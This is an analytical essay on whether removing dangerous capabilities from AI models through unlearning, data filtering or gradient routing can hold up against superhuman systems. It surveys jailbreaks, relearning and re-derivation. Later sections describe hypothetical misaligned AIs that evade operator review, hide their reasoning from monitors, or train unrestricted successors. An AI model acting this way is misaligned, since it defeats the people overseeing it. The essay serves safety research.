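# Whether removing dangerous capabilities from AI models can still work when the models are superhuman

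## What capability removal is and what is in dispute

Capability removal is the attempt to make an AI model unable, not just unwilling, to do a dangerous task such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. It grew out of concern about the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which absorb a great deal of science and engineering from their training text. Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, the virology that helps a researcher make a vaccine can also help someone make a virus deadlier. Researchers have built and tested removal methods on models weaker than those the methods may one day have to restrain. The dispute is over whether the methods would still do any good on a model that outperforms the best human scientists.

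### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model is a neural network whose abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights mainly through pretraining, in which they feed the network an enormous body of text. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole text, where x_t is the token at position t.

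The training objective has no term for facts. A network learns virology because encoding some of it in its weights helps it predict virology papers. That knowledge is spread over weights that also encode other subjects, such as cooking and tax law. It is hard to remove afterwards because nobody entered it by hand and there is no index of where it is stored.

Later training mostly shapes how the model uses what it has already learned. Developers train it on sample conversations, then reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The model learns to adopt a certain tone, follow instructions and decline some requests. This stage can also add skills, especially in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

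### Four families of method

One test sorts the methods: once the developer has finished, is the knowledge still in the weights?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) called it the primary safeguard against misuse. Developers often pair it with safeguard classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they judge dangerous. Neither safeguard changes the knowledge stored in the underlying model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges of the company's own safeguards. A determined attacker may therefore find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past them. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is restricted mainly to verified organisations, is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 with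 fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If so, the public model also contains the capabilities available to those organisations. Refusal training and classifiers are therefore not forms of capability removal, but the existing safeguards that it would have to outperform.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge, but the word is used for several different things. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve it for cases where the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Work on dangerous capabilities mostly has a looser aim, such as scrambling the network's internal activity on dangerous text. The target is hard to define partly because it depends on policy. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide whether to remove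 only step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry.

Data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the knowledge never enters the weights, except through text the filter missed. The developer must separate a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, from a retain domain, everything it should still know. Each filtered dataset also yields only one model, so a developer who wants a second version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory must pay for a second pretraining run, as Anthropic points out.

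Gradient routing is meant to avoid that drawback. It steers what a model learns from dangerous data into a part of the network that the developer can delete. In GRAM, the version that Anthropic developed with the research group AE Studio, every layer of the network has an extra group of neurons for each dual-use category. When a piece of training text concerns virology, the general weights are frozen and only the virology group learns from it. The developer can then delete that group for the public and keep it for trusted users. If the routing worked, deleting the group removes the knowledge from the model. With four groups, a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models. Data filtering and gradient routing together make up removal during pretraining.

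Under the strict definition, unlearning aims to produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the dangerous text. Perfect data filtering would produce the same result, so unlearning can at best match perfect filtering. But a model that never saw the text might still be able to work out what was in it. Removing the knowledge therefore removes the capability only if the model cannot get the knowledge back.

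### How removed knowledge can return

There are four routes.

- The knowledge was only hidden. The weights still hold it, and a suitable prompt brings it out. Jailbreaks do this to refusal training, and Yoon and colleagues report that paraphrases, mixed queries or a change of language are frequently enough to recover content that a model had supposedly unlearned.
- Relearning: further training brings the knowledge back. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite a string of studies in which a handful of examples sufficed. Such speed suggests that the knowledge had never left, and *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* explains it in those terms: the new training simply reconnects prompts to a structure that is still intact. The inference needs some care, though. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model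 unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some of these tests introduce substantial new information, and so may teach the model afresh what they are supposed to detect.
- In-context supply: someone puts the missing knowledge into the prompt, as documents, or gives the model a search tool. No weight has to change. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens at once, by TecAdmin's listing, which is room for several textbooks.
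- Re-derivation: the model works the knowledge out, by reasoning or experiment, from what it still knows. *critique of machine unlearning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to three facts. If A and B together imply C, a model that knows A and B and can reason may arrive at C, whatever the developer did to C. To prevent this the developer must delete A or B as well, or cripple the model's reasoning in general, or somehow block the inference for that one pair of facts. Barez and colleagues have the same worry about chemistry, where a model might reassemble a deleted synthesis pathway from harmless knowledge that it kept.

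Greater capability affects some of these routes more than others. Whether knowledge was only hidden, and how easily an attacker can retrain it, depends heavily on the removal method. Whether a model can use knowledge supplied in its context, or re-derive what was removed, depends much more on how capable the model is, since a stronger model gets more out of a document and needs fewer hints to reach a conclusion. Researchers can therefore use a small model to test fairly whether knowledge was only hidden, but they learn very little about re-derivation, because the small model would have failed at it anyway.

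### Open and closed weights

It also matters who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. Users can leave out the classifiers, train away the refusals and try to make the model relearn removed capabilities for as long as they like, without the developer seeing it. The model itself has only the protections the developer gave it before release.

A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an interface (an API). The provider can monitor requests, block some of them, suspend accounts and repair a weakness after someone finds it. Li and colleagues add that a provider could serve an unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved virologists and security professionals. Outsiders can still retrain some closed-weight models, because some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's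 own data. Li and colleagues propose applying unlearning again after the customer's training and before the model goes into service.

The eight new models in TecAdmin's roundup, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, are all closed, so their developers can monitor how they are used. Removing capabilities from these models is worthwhile only if it adds enough protection beyond monitoring. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer alternatives to removal.

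### The usual yardstick

Much of the research on removal relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Before any removal, the open model Yi-34B scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity, according to a version of the benchmark paper that counts 4,157 questions. A removal method does well if it lowers the WMDP score towards 25% without reducing general knowledge, which researchers usually check with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

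A public list of questions about real weapon recipes would help attackers, so the benchmark uses "proxy" questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. There is some evidence that the substitution works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

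So a WMDP score probably does track knowledge of more dangerous things. But it is a much poorer guide to ability, because making a weapon takes a long sequence of steps, many of them physical, and WMDP only tests whether a model can pick the right answer out of four. Li and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't establish ability, since a model can know the answers and still lack the reasoning to combine them. They treat low scores as more informative, because a model that fails the test likely lacks the knowledge needed to help.

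A low WMDP score looks like weaker evidence of successful removal when the model is very capable. Li and colleagues take the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it rates most probable, with no worked reasoning and no documents to consult. This procedure tests recall, so a model could fail it and still find the answer given time and reference material, which is the case that matters for superhuman systems. Yoon and colleagues separately object that a lower WMDP score shows suppression of a capability but does not establish that the training data no longer influences the model.

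### Superhuman systems and the question

A superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, including research.

Models of late 2026 do not appear to meet that definition, though they come close in places, most clearly in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and credited Claude with the crucial steps, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. By 21 November the proof had passed formal checks by computer, but the assessment by other mathematicians was still pending, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof is right, Engadget's *Anthropic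 employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports. Models are less impressive at everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, with humans still central to the work. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most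 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the figure.

If the Riemann proof stands, a model could plausibly re-derive removed knowledge, at least in a field that needs no laboratory. The question is then which of these methods would still reduce the risk from a model that can do original research.

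Capability removal does not have to make misuse impossible to lower risk. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what it would be with only their other resources. A method that adds months to an attacker's project, or forces the attacker to make requests that a provider can see, may reduce uplift even if the attacker could eventually defeat it.

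There are three competing positions. The pessimistic one is that removal will fail because a superhuman system can re-derive or look up whatever its developers took out. Some researchers argue instead that removal during pretraining works better on larger models because the compute slowdown is greater. Compute slowdown is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the forget domain. Others hold that removal need only delay misuse until defences such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders can catch up.

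## The case that removal will fail against superhuman systems

People who expect removal to fail mostly don't blame today's methods. They would expect it to fail even if a developer could delete exactly the right knowledge and nothing else, because a good enough reasoner could work out what was missing. Their argument has four premises, all of them at least partly empirical:

1. Most dangerous knowledge follows from knowledge with legitimate uses, or is within reach of a researcher who has that knowledge. This is an empirical claim, and its truth probably varies by subject.
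2. Developers will keep the legitimate knowledge and the general ability to reason, because customers pay for both. This is a forecast about companies, but it depends on an empirical question: how much usefulness a developer would have to give up.
3. A superhuman system can get from the knowledge it still has to the knowledge its developers removed, by reasoning or, where reasoning isn't enough, by experiment. This is empirical too, though nobody can test it directly before such systems exist.
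4. Training cannot block that step for dangerous subjects alone, because any block will either be easy to get around or damage the model's reasoning elsewhere. This is an empirical claim about how neural networks learn.

A superhuman system can therefore regain the dangerous knowledge its developers removed, so it can still do the dangerous task.

History gives the argument some support, because people invented every existing weapon without having read about it first. This kind of knowledge can therefore be re-derived in principle. But the inventors often needed large teams, laboratories and years of failed attempts, so their success is much weaker evidence that re-derivation is easy. The argument's conclusion also leaves out how much effort re-derivation would take, and someone could accept it and still think removal worthwhile.

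### Deleting one fact out of three

The LessWrong critique of unlearning, with its three facts A, B and C, has the clearest account of why a block would fail.

Suppose a developer tries to remove from a model the harmless fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The developer deletes everything about boiling water on mountains, but the model still contains the facts that water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower and that air pressure falls with altitude. A user then asks why pasta takes so long to cook at a ski lodge. If the model can reason, it combines the two remaining facts to derive the deleted one, so the deletion only adds a few steps to its reasoning.

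The developer could delete A or B as well. But without A, the model couldn't explain how a pressure cooker works, and without B it couldn't explain why airliners have pressurised cabins. Deleting A may not be enough, because A follows from more basic physics about how molecules escape from a liquid. If the model knew this physics and reasoned well, it could work out A and then C, so the developer would have to delete some of the physics too.

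The same point holds for any number of facts. Removal succeeds only if the model can't work out the dangerous knowledge from what is left. A model that reasons better can work out more from the same facts, so a deletion that was big enough for one model may be too small for its successor. The developer then has to delete more, and each further deletion removes more knowledge that people wanted the model to have. The argument is therefore strongest for superhuman systems.

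Another option is to weaken the model's ability to draw inferences. This would protect C, but it would also ruin the model for nearly everything else, since most useful answers require combining two facts.

The last option is to patch the inference by training the model not to combine A and B in this one case, while leaving both facts and its general reasoning intact. According to the critique, this is unlikely to work because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and "reason normally, except here" is not simple. Training would probably produce something simpler. The model might learn to avoid the subject when "boiling" and "mountain" appear together. A question about soup at base camp would then get past the patch, and a little further training might undo it. Or the model might learn something too broad and become unreliable about pressure and altitude in general.

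A user can also split the question across two conversations, asking for the air pressure at 4,000 metres in one and the boiling point of water at that pressure in the other. Both questions are harmless, and the user makes the final inference. A patch that blocked either answer would amount to deleting A or B.

It is unclear how much of this argument carries over to dangerous knowledge. The tendency towards simple functions is a reason to expect patches to fail, but it isn't a proof. The critique also presents as an opinion its claim that much of the world's knowledge is connected in this way, and it accepts that unlearning could work for clusters of facts with few connections to anything else, such as private data. A model couldn't deduce who owns the ski lodge from physics, for example. Some of what makes a dangerous procedure work in practice may be like the owner's name, in that experimenters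 found it by trial and error and nobody could have deduced it. A superhuman system would then need a laboratory, or a person willing to work in one, and the argument would depend on the words "by experiment" in its third premise.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, describe the problem of compositional generalization, in which a model can combine familiar pieces into something it never learned as a whole. They think this makes it very difficult to guarantee absolutely that a removed capability will not return, and they would rely on safeguards around the deployed model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, to catch what it re-derives. They still reject what they call the "futility of removal", a slightly different objection that hazardous knowledge is too entangled with the rest for anyone to cut it out cleanly.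 Better tools for locating knowledge in a network would help with entanglement but not with inference, because a model can re-derive a fact that is no longer stored anywhere in it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The argument draws on older writing about AI systems that pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a pattern in such systems that he called the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose a system chooses whichever action scores highest on some measure, and its programmers dislike that action, X. They add a penalty for everything they think of as X. The system's new best action is then often the one most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

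The main example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is a system with the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it plans research into a new one. Further penalties lead it to consider building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly, the programmers can no longer change its goals.

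In this story, each penalty covers the bad options that the programmers can see at the time, so the trouble returns whenever a more capable system gains new ones. Good behaviour after the latest patch is therefore poor evidence of how the system will behave once it is more capable. Tests of removal would have the same weakness if they showed only that a model couldn't yet work around the missing capability.

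Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the pattern:

- The system searches for ways to reach a goal, so that blocking one way leads it to others.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could check every square and be sure that no other square does the job of the centre.
- The programmers can't fully specify what they value. If they could, they would simply tell the system to avoid everything bad.

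When someone misuses a model, the user supplies the goal and the model searches for a way to reach it. Chemistry offers many possibilities to search, and nobody has a complete description of what counts as dangerous in it. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of one synthesis might unintentionally lead it to make harmful substances from other materials by another pathway.

However, the analogy between penalties and removal is weak in one respect, because a penalized system still knows about the forbidden option and can search for alternatives close to it. A model with no knowledge of X has no particular reason to search near X, and may need a user who already knows roughly where to look. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is therefore stronger against refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place, than against perfect data filtering. It works against filtering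 only if the goal alone is enough to lead the search to the right area.

In a comment on the Arbital page, someone whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul accepts the reasoning but thinks it counts against building a system to maximise something and then adding exceptions. He thinks nobody sensible would do this, and he sees the pattern as a reason to build something else. Yudkowsky suspects that they really disagree about whether advanced systems will end up searching a rich space for the best option, whatever their designers intended. A language model that only answers questions may not do much of this searching, but an agent told to keep trying until an experiment succeeds does a great deal of it.

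Yudkowsky's own remedy is to let a system act only within approved categories, rather than forbidding bad ones. The equivalent for training data, which Siddiqui and colleagues call data curation, is to list the wanted capabilities and collect text only for those. They point out that no list can cover everything a developer might want, so in practice curation may be limited to the most general capabilities. A developer who chose curation would reject the second premise and sell a narrower product.

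### Skills that rebuild what was blocked

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote about systems trained not to deceive people, but his reasoning applies to removal too. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that very long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because human operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about this, since doing so is a first step towards evading the review.

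The AI still has its other problem-solving abilities, so it treats the delay as an obstacle and looks for patterns in past delays. When its reasoning keeps breaking off, it restates the problem as a graph of points and weighted connections, an abstract form it also uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators are just points on this graph, so nothing triggers the block. The AI finds that it can avoid the delay by waiting for a certain weekday and sending about a dozen small requests first. It has then evaded the review without having any thought that its training would block as deceptive.

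Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to reason like this. But he does claim that each habit in it is useful, that intelligence largely consists of combining such habits in new ways, and that training a system not to combine them would be "crippling". Weakening inference raises the same difficulty, but here the problem extends beyond logical deduction. Changing the representation of a problem, simplifying it and looking for an analogy can all lead back to a blocked idea.

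He also stresses that deceiving the operators would still help the AI reach its goals, however training had changed its thoughts. Similarly, deleting every text about a poison does not make it less toxic, and a system that investigates the world well enough may discover that it is poisonous.

Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could make it so that deception actually wouldn't help the system, or they could ensure that the system never combines its thoughts in ways that lead to deception. He thinks the second would require a much deeper understanding of the system's mind than penalising bad behaviour does. For misuse, the first would mean making the attack fail, for example by preparing defences against it, which doesn't depend on what the model knows.

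In 2025, a LessWrong commenter applied the argument of *Deep Deceptiveness* to data filtering, in response to Kyle O'Brien's announcement of a paper on removing dangerous biology from training data. The commenter wrote that a user could describe what a device should do without naming it, and that the model would reconstruct the design with the same circuits that make it useful elsewhere. Reconstruction might not take much originality, because ordinary physics, engineering, fiction and news stories could contain "shadows" of the missing knowledge. But the commenter conceded that language models had so far been poor at this sort of invention and that filtering might be enough for the models of the time. Another reader was surprised that a model could know so much biology and chemistry without working out how to make weapons, and took this as a sign that it wasn't very intelligent.

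Neither comment reported a test, but researchers can check their prediction that the gap left by filtering should matter less as models get better at combining ideas in harmless subjects.

### When the system has its own reason

So far, the goal has come from a user. The pessimistic case changes if the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the missing knowledge would help it achieve them.

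An ordinary user who wants a model to re-derive removed knowledge has to know what to ask for, and the provider can see the request. A misaligned system could work on the problem without any suspicious request, by doing a little of it during each of many legitimate tasks. It could also notice on its own that knowledge was missing. In Soares's story, a monitoring process finds that certain thoughts fail in one form but work in another, and it treats the difference as a malfunction to repair. Removal leaves no thoughts that fail in this way, but a system with deep knowledge of every neighbouring field might still notice that it knew oddly little about one subject.

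A superhuman model might not need to restore the missing knowledge in its own weights. Soares mentions an extreme case in which the AI writes another AI to do the work and doesn't copy its restrictions across. For a filtered model, this could mean training a successor on unfiltered text. A model that keeps learning after deployment might also pick up the missing knowledge while working. A reader raised both this possibility and re-derivation with Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM.

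The knowledge worth removing would be different too. Virology matters if the danger is a user who wants a pathogen, but a system that wants to avoid oversight has more use for knowing how its developers test and monitor it. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues for removing such details, using the example of a model that secretly aims to infiltrate AI safety research. If the model doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions or what its tests look like, it can do less damage. It might work these things out, but its overseers would be more likely to catch it if it did so in written reasoning they could read.

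That last condition is hard to meet with a superhuman system, which could have the motive and skill to hide its reasoning. If overseers can't read the reasoning, re-deriving the removed knowledge would leave no obvious trace. Lacking the knowledge would still slow the system down, which may help before it becomes superhuman. For that reason, one reader of O'Brien's 2025 thread wanted to filter out all data about programming and hacking. They expected a superintelligent system to escape anyway but hoped to gain time to stop a less capable one. They doubted that any developer would agree, since coding ability is one of the main commercial reasons for building these systems.

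### Kyle O'Brien's change of mind

O'Brien has recently become more pessimistic about filtering. He was the first author of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which presented filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. In autumn 2026 he wrote on LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for such models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't hold up as capabilities improve.

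His reasons mostly concern attackers who supply the missing material, rather than models that re-derive it. An attacker who has the weights can train the model on the material or put it in the prompt. The paper had already acknowledged both routes, but he now thinks they matter more. In 2025 he had argued in a footnote that an attacker who could give a model a search tool would gain little from the model, since the attacker could use the same tool directly. He now thinks he based that argument too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right documents could still gain a lot from a system that does the work.

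This gives the pessimists a second argument. Even if the third premise is false and a system can't derive some fact, a user may be able to supply it, so removal could still fail for open-weight models. The argument is weaker for closed models, where the provider can inspect prompts and restrict further training. It also assumes that the attacker can find the missing material, which won't always be possible for the most dangerous details.

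O'Brien now thinks that a robust method would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject even when someone trains it to, and from reasoning about the subject when someone supplies the material. He thinks nobody knows how to do this yet, and that scaling up existing techniques won't be enough. He also regrets that the 2025 paper focused on what filtering could do, and now thinks it should have put more emphasis on how an attacker would get around filtering. In his post, he reinterprets known weaknesses without new experiments. His argument deserves some weight because he is disputing the optimistic reading of his own work, but his evidence is mostly his experience of using newer models.

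The replies disputed his account of the industry more than his technical argument. One person had seen little about filtering from open-model developers and asked which companies treated it as a robust solution. Another thought that companies which advertise filtering tend to release poor models under a familiar name, so their safeguards hardly matter. Someone replied that the Chinese developer Moonshot had said it filtered data for a new model in its Kimi series, and that a model with such strong benchmark results could not be dismissed. The second person answered that the version whose weights Moonshot planned to release might be quite different from the capable one.

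By contrast, one person replied that they had become "more bullish" about data filtering, but didn't explain why in that reply.

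## The cases for removal: that it strengthens with scale, and that delay is enough

Some researchers who defend capability removal think the benefit of removal during pretraining grows with model size, while others think removal only has to delay dangerous capabilities. The two views are compatible, but they would fail for different reasons. Evidence that large models re-derive what filtering took out would badly damage the scaling argument, but it would undermine the delay argument only if re-derivation were also easy.

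### Leaving knowledge out

The scaling argument starts from how developers train models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training only draws them out in a usable form. Once an ability is in the base model, it is extremely hard to remove, so developers who rely on refusals have to keep patching jailbreaks as attackers find them.

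Rephrasing a request cannot bring out a procedure that the model never learned. The attacker has to retrain the model, supply the missing information in context, or get the model to re-derive it, which usually takes more skill, time or computing than copying a jailbreak from the internet. The difference is smaller for open-weight models, because one skilled person can retrain the model and upload the result for everyone else.

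In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that a model used where the stakes are high should know only what it needs for its job. He preferred removing a capability to training the model to refuse, because developers can only train refusals for the kinds of request they anticipate. A capability the model lacks can't contribute to any failure, including one that nobody thought to test for. Computer security has a similar principle, least privilege, under which a user gets only the permissions that a task requires. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites this principle in support of GRAM.

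Casper was less sure that anyone could achieve this. One way is data curation, which means training only on wanted material. But he thought that a model could probably learn to do harmful things from data that looked harmless, and that one trained on very restricted data might not be smart enough for the jobs people wanted done. He also set a demanding standard for success. A model without bioweapons knowledge should still be unable to help a would-be bioterrorist who showed it the relevant papers. It could look things up in them, but it shouldn't be good at doing anything new with them. Filtering alone doesn't ensure that, which is much of what now worries O'Brien.

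Rathi and Radford found that they could still train models to refuse questions about a dangerous subject that had been filtered out of their training data, so developers could use removal and refusal training together. A model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to recognise it poorly, and so to be bad at refusing. A commenter on Casper's post feared that a model trained on harmless text would be like a rabbit with no defence against predators. Rathi and Radford think refusal training still works because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It can't make fine distinctions within the missing subject, but it doesn't need to if the developer wants it to refuse every question on that subject.

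### Why removal might get stronger

In both Rathi and Radford's experiments and those on GRAM, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed capabilities as both grew, over the range of sizes tested. This is evidence against the pessimists' expectation that removal will weaken as models improve.

Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When a small model learns to predict virology papers, most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and how scientific sentences are usually structured. A filtered model can learn the same things from papers on other subjects, so the two models predict virology about equally well. A larger model has already learned most of these general patterns, so what it still has to learn from virology papers is mostly virology, which the filtered model can't learn from the rest of its training data.

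Rathi and Radford describe the same pattern in terms of scaling exponents, which measure how quickly a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Suppose error on the forget domain falls as C^(−a) for an unfiltered model and as C^(−b) for a filtered one, where C is compute, b is smaller than a, and the constants are the same. A filtered model trained with compute C then does only as well there as an unfiltered one trained with C^(b/a). The compute slowdown is C divided by C^(b/a), or C^(1 − b/a), which grows with C. If the pattern continued up to superhuman systems, removal would be most effective on the models pessimists worry about most.

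The doubtful step is the assumption that the filtered model can't learn virology from the data that remains. This is fair for a model that reasons poorly, but a better reasoner might infer some of the virology from other biology. A curve fitted to models that can't do this won't show when it starts.

Rathi and Radford accept that the trend might reverse, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter missed, or from a handful of examples it found with a search tool. They cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an early hint of this. Its training documents were in English, with only occasional phrases of French, yet researchers could get it to produce some basic French.

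Sorting the data may also become harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data. The filter in their experiments also selects text *about* the forget domain, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better at the dangerous task. The two kinds of text overlap a lot, but a passage may improve the model at that task without mentioning the subject. With a superhuman system, such passages might look harmless to everyone who checked them.

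Gradient routing might help here. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM still separated knowledge fairly well when much of the dangerous text had no label. They suggest that once training on labelled virology text has made one group of neurons good at virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes the same neurons, so deleting them also removes some of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. They haven't confirmed this directly, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

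### The exchange about re-derivation

When Roland and colleagues announced GRAM on LessWrong in July 2026, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models could learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, which GRAM imitates, and that both would still be useful. The respondent gave the example of someone who feeds an advanced model a huge amount of virology, from which the model works out how to build a weapon. They argued that removal would still help because this takes extra compute and the developer of a closed model could watch it happen.

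The point about compute holds as a comparison. A model that already knows virology doesn't have to read millions of tokens about it first, so an attacker is never better off with the filtered model. But the extra cost protects people only under some further assumptions:

- The cost has to be large for the attacker. Reading a few million tokens is affordable for many people, so most of the protection would have to come from the reasoning that follows, or from the difficulty of finding the right documents.
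- Attackers can't share the result. If one of them derives the instructions and saves them, the next can paste a few pages into the prompt, or do without the model.
- The cost has to stay high as models improve, although better reasoning may make the same derivation cheaper with each generation.

Monitoring works only for closed models, and only if the developer can distinguish an attack from ordinary work. Vaccine researchers upload virology papers too, so the papers alone don't reveal the user's purpose. The developer would also need to be able to read the model's reasoning, and to see enough of it in one place to notice a pattern. A careful user could spread the work over several accounts, and a superhuman system might do most of the reasoning without writing it down. However, a monitor wouldn't need to follow all the reasoning if it could recognise and block the weapon instructions at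 the end.

Rathi and Radford explain better why removal would make monitoring easier. An unfiltered model can answer a disguised question in one sentence, which gives a safeguard classifier very little evidence. A filtered model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, and each step would give the classifier more evidence of what the user wanted. They therefore expect filtering to remain useful even if its effect on knowledge weakens in very large models. On this view, removal can help even if the model can re-derive what was removed, as long as doing so takes many visible steps.

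In the earlier discussion of Casper's post, one reader objected that most work on unlearning did not address knowledge that a model could assemble from many harmless texts, such as textbooks on biology and computer science. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea answered that removing the openly dangerous texts could still help, because the model might then have to spell out its reasoning, where people could monitor it.

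The reply under the GRAM post was deliberately limited to knowledge in the prompt, so it didn't really answer the reader's question about continual learning. A model that updates its weights as it works may have to derive the removed knowledge only once. After that, it no longer needs the extra compute or the long chain of reasoning that would have alerted a monitor. A developer could restore the original weights after serving each customer, but would then lose much of the benefit of continual learning.

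### Removing what is hard to rediscover

Fabien Roger, who has studied unlearning with Aghyad Deeb, makes a more limited claim about unlearning that removes information from a model's weights. Researchers often aimed for less, such as making a model resist known jailbreaks.

Roger argues that true removal is relatively easy to check. A tester takes a set of unrelated facts that should all be gone, retrains the model on some of them, and asks about the rest. Since the facts are unrelated, learning some shouldn't help with the others. If the model can now answer questions about the others, it still had the information. The test should also be fairly hard for a model to pass by withholding answers, because the retraining pushes it to answer as well as it can.

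The benefit of removal then depends on how hard the information is to rediscover. Roger thinks some information is so hard to rediscover that deleting it would help even with an AI that was very good at reasoning in ways people can't read. An AI could rediscover other information if it had enough time to think, and for this he relies on developers doing at least basic monitoring of its written reasoning. He also thinks some abilities can't be removed this robustly, and that there will be more of them as AIs become more powerful.

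His main concern is an AI that tries to take over, though he thinks removal would also help against misuse of memorised facts. He expects removal to be useful in the period when AIs first become both very dangerous and very useful. Like the pessimists, he doesn't expect it to reduce the risk of takeover by "radically superintelligent" AIs. This leaves unclear whether he would expect it to help with a system somewhat better than the best human experts.

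He was also cautious about filtering. A filter good enough to stop a large model from guessing the forbidden facts might damage its performance on related tasks. A developer would also have to get the filter right on the first full-sized attempt, because trials on smaller models wouldn't be perfectly informative. The scaling argument has the same problem, since its evidence comes from small models.

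### Buying time

The case for removal as a delay depends on somebody using the time to adapt, not on the scaling trend continuing. New technologies often bring risks of misuse and accidents, and societies typically adapt to them over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why a delay may be the most anyone can get. The cost of training the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. She thinks something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A policy for the most advanced models can focus on a few very expensive systems, but the worry with misuse is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack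 the power grid, that keeps getting cheaper.

She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Trying to keep an AI capability out of everyone's hands forever would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

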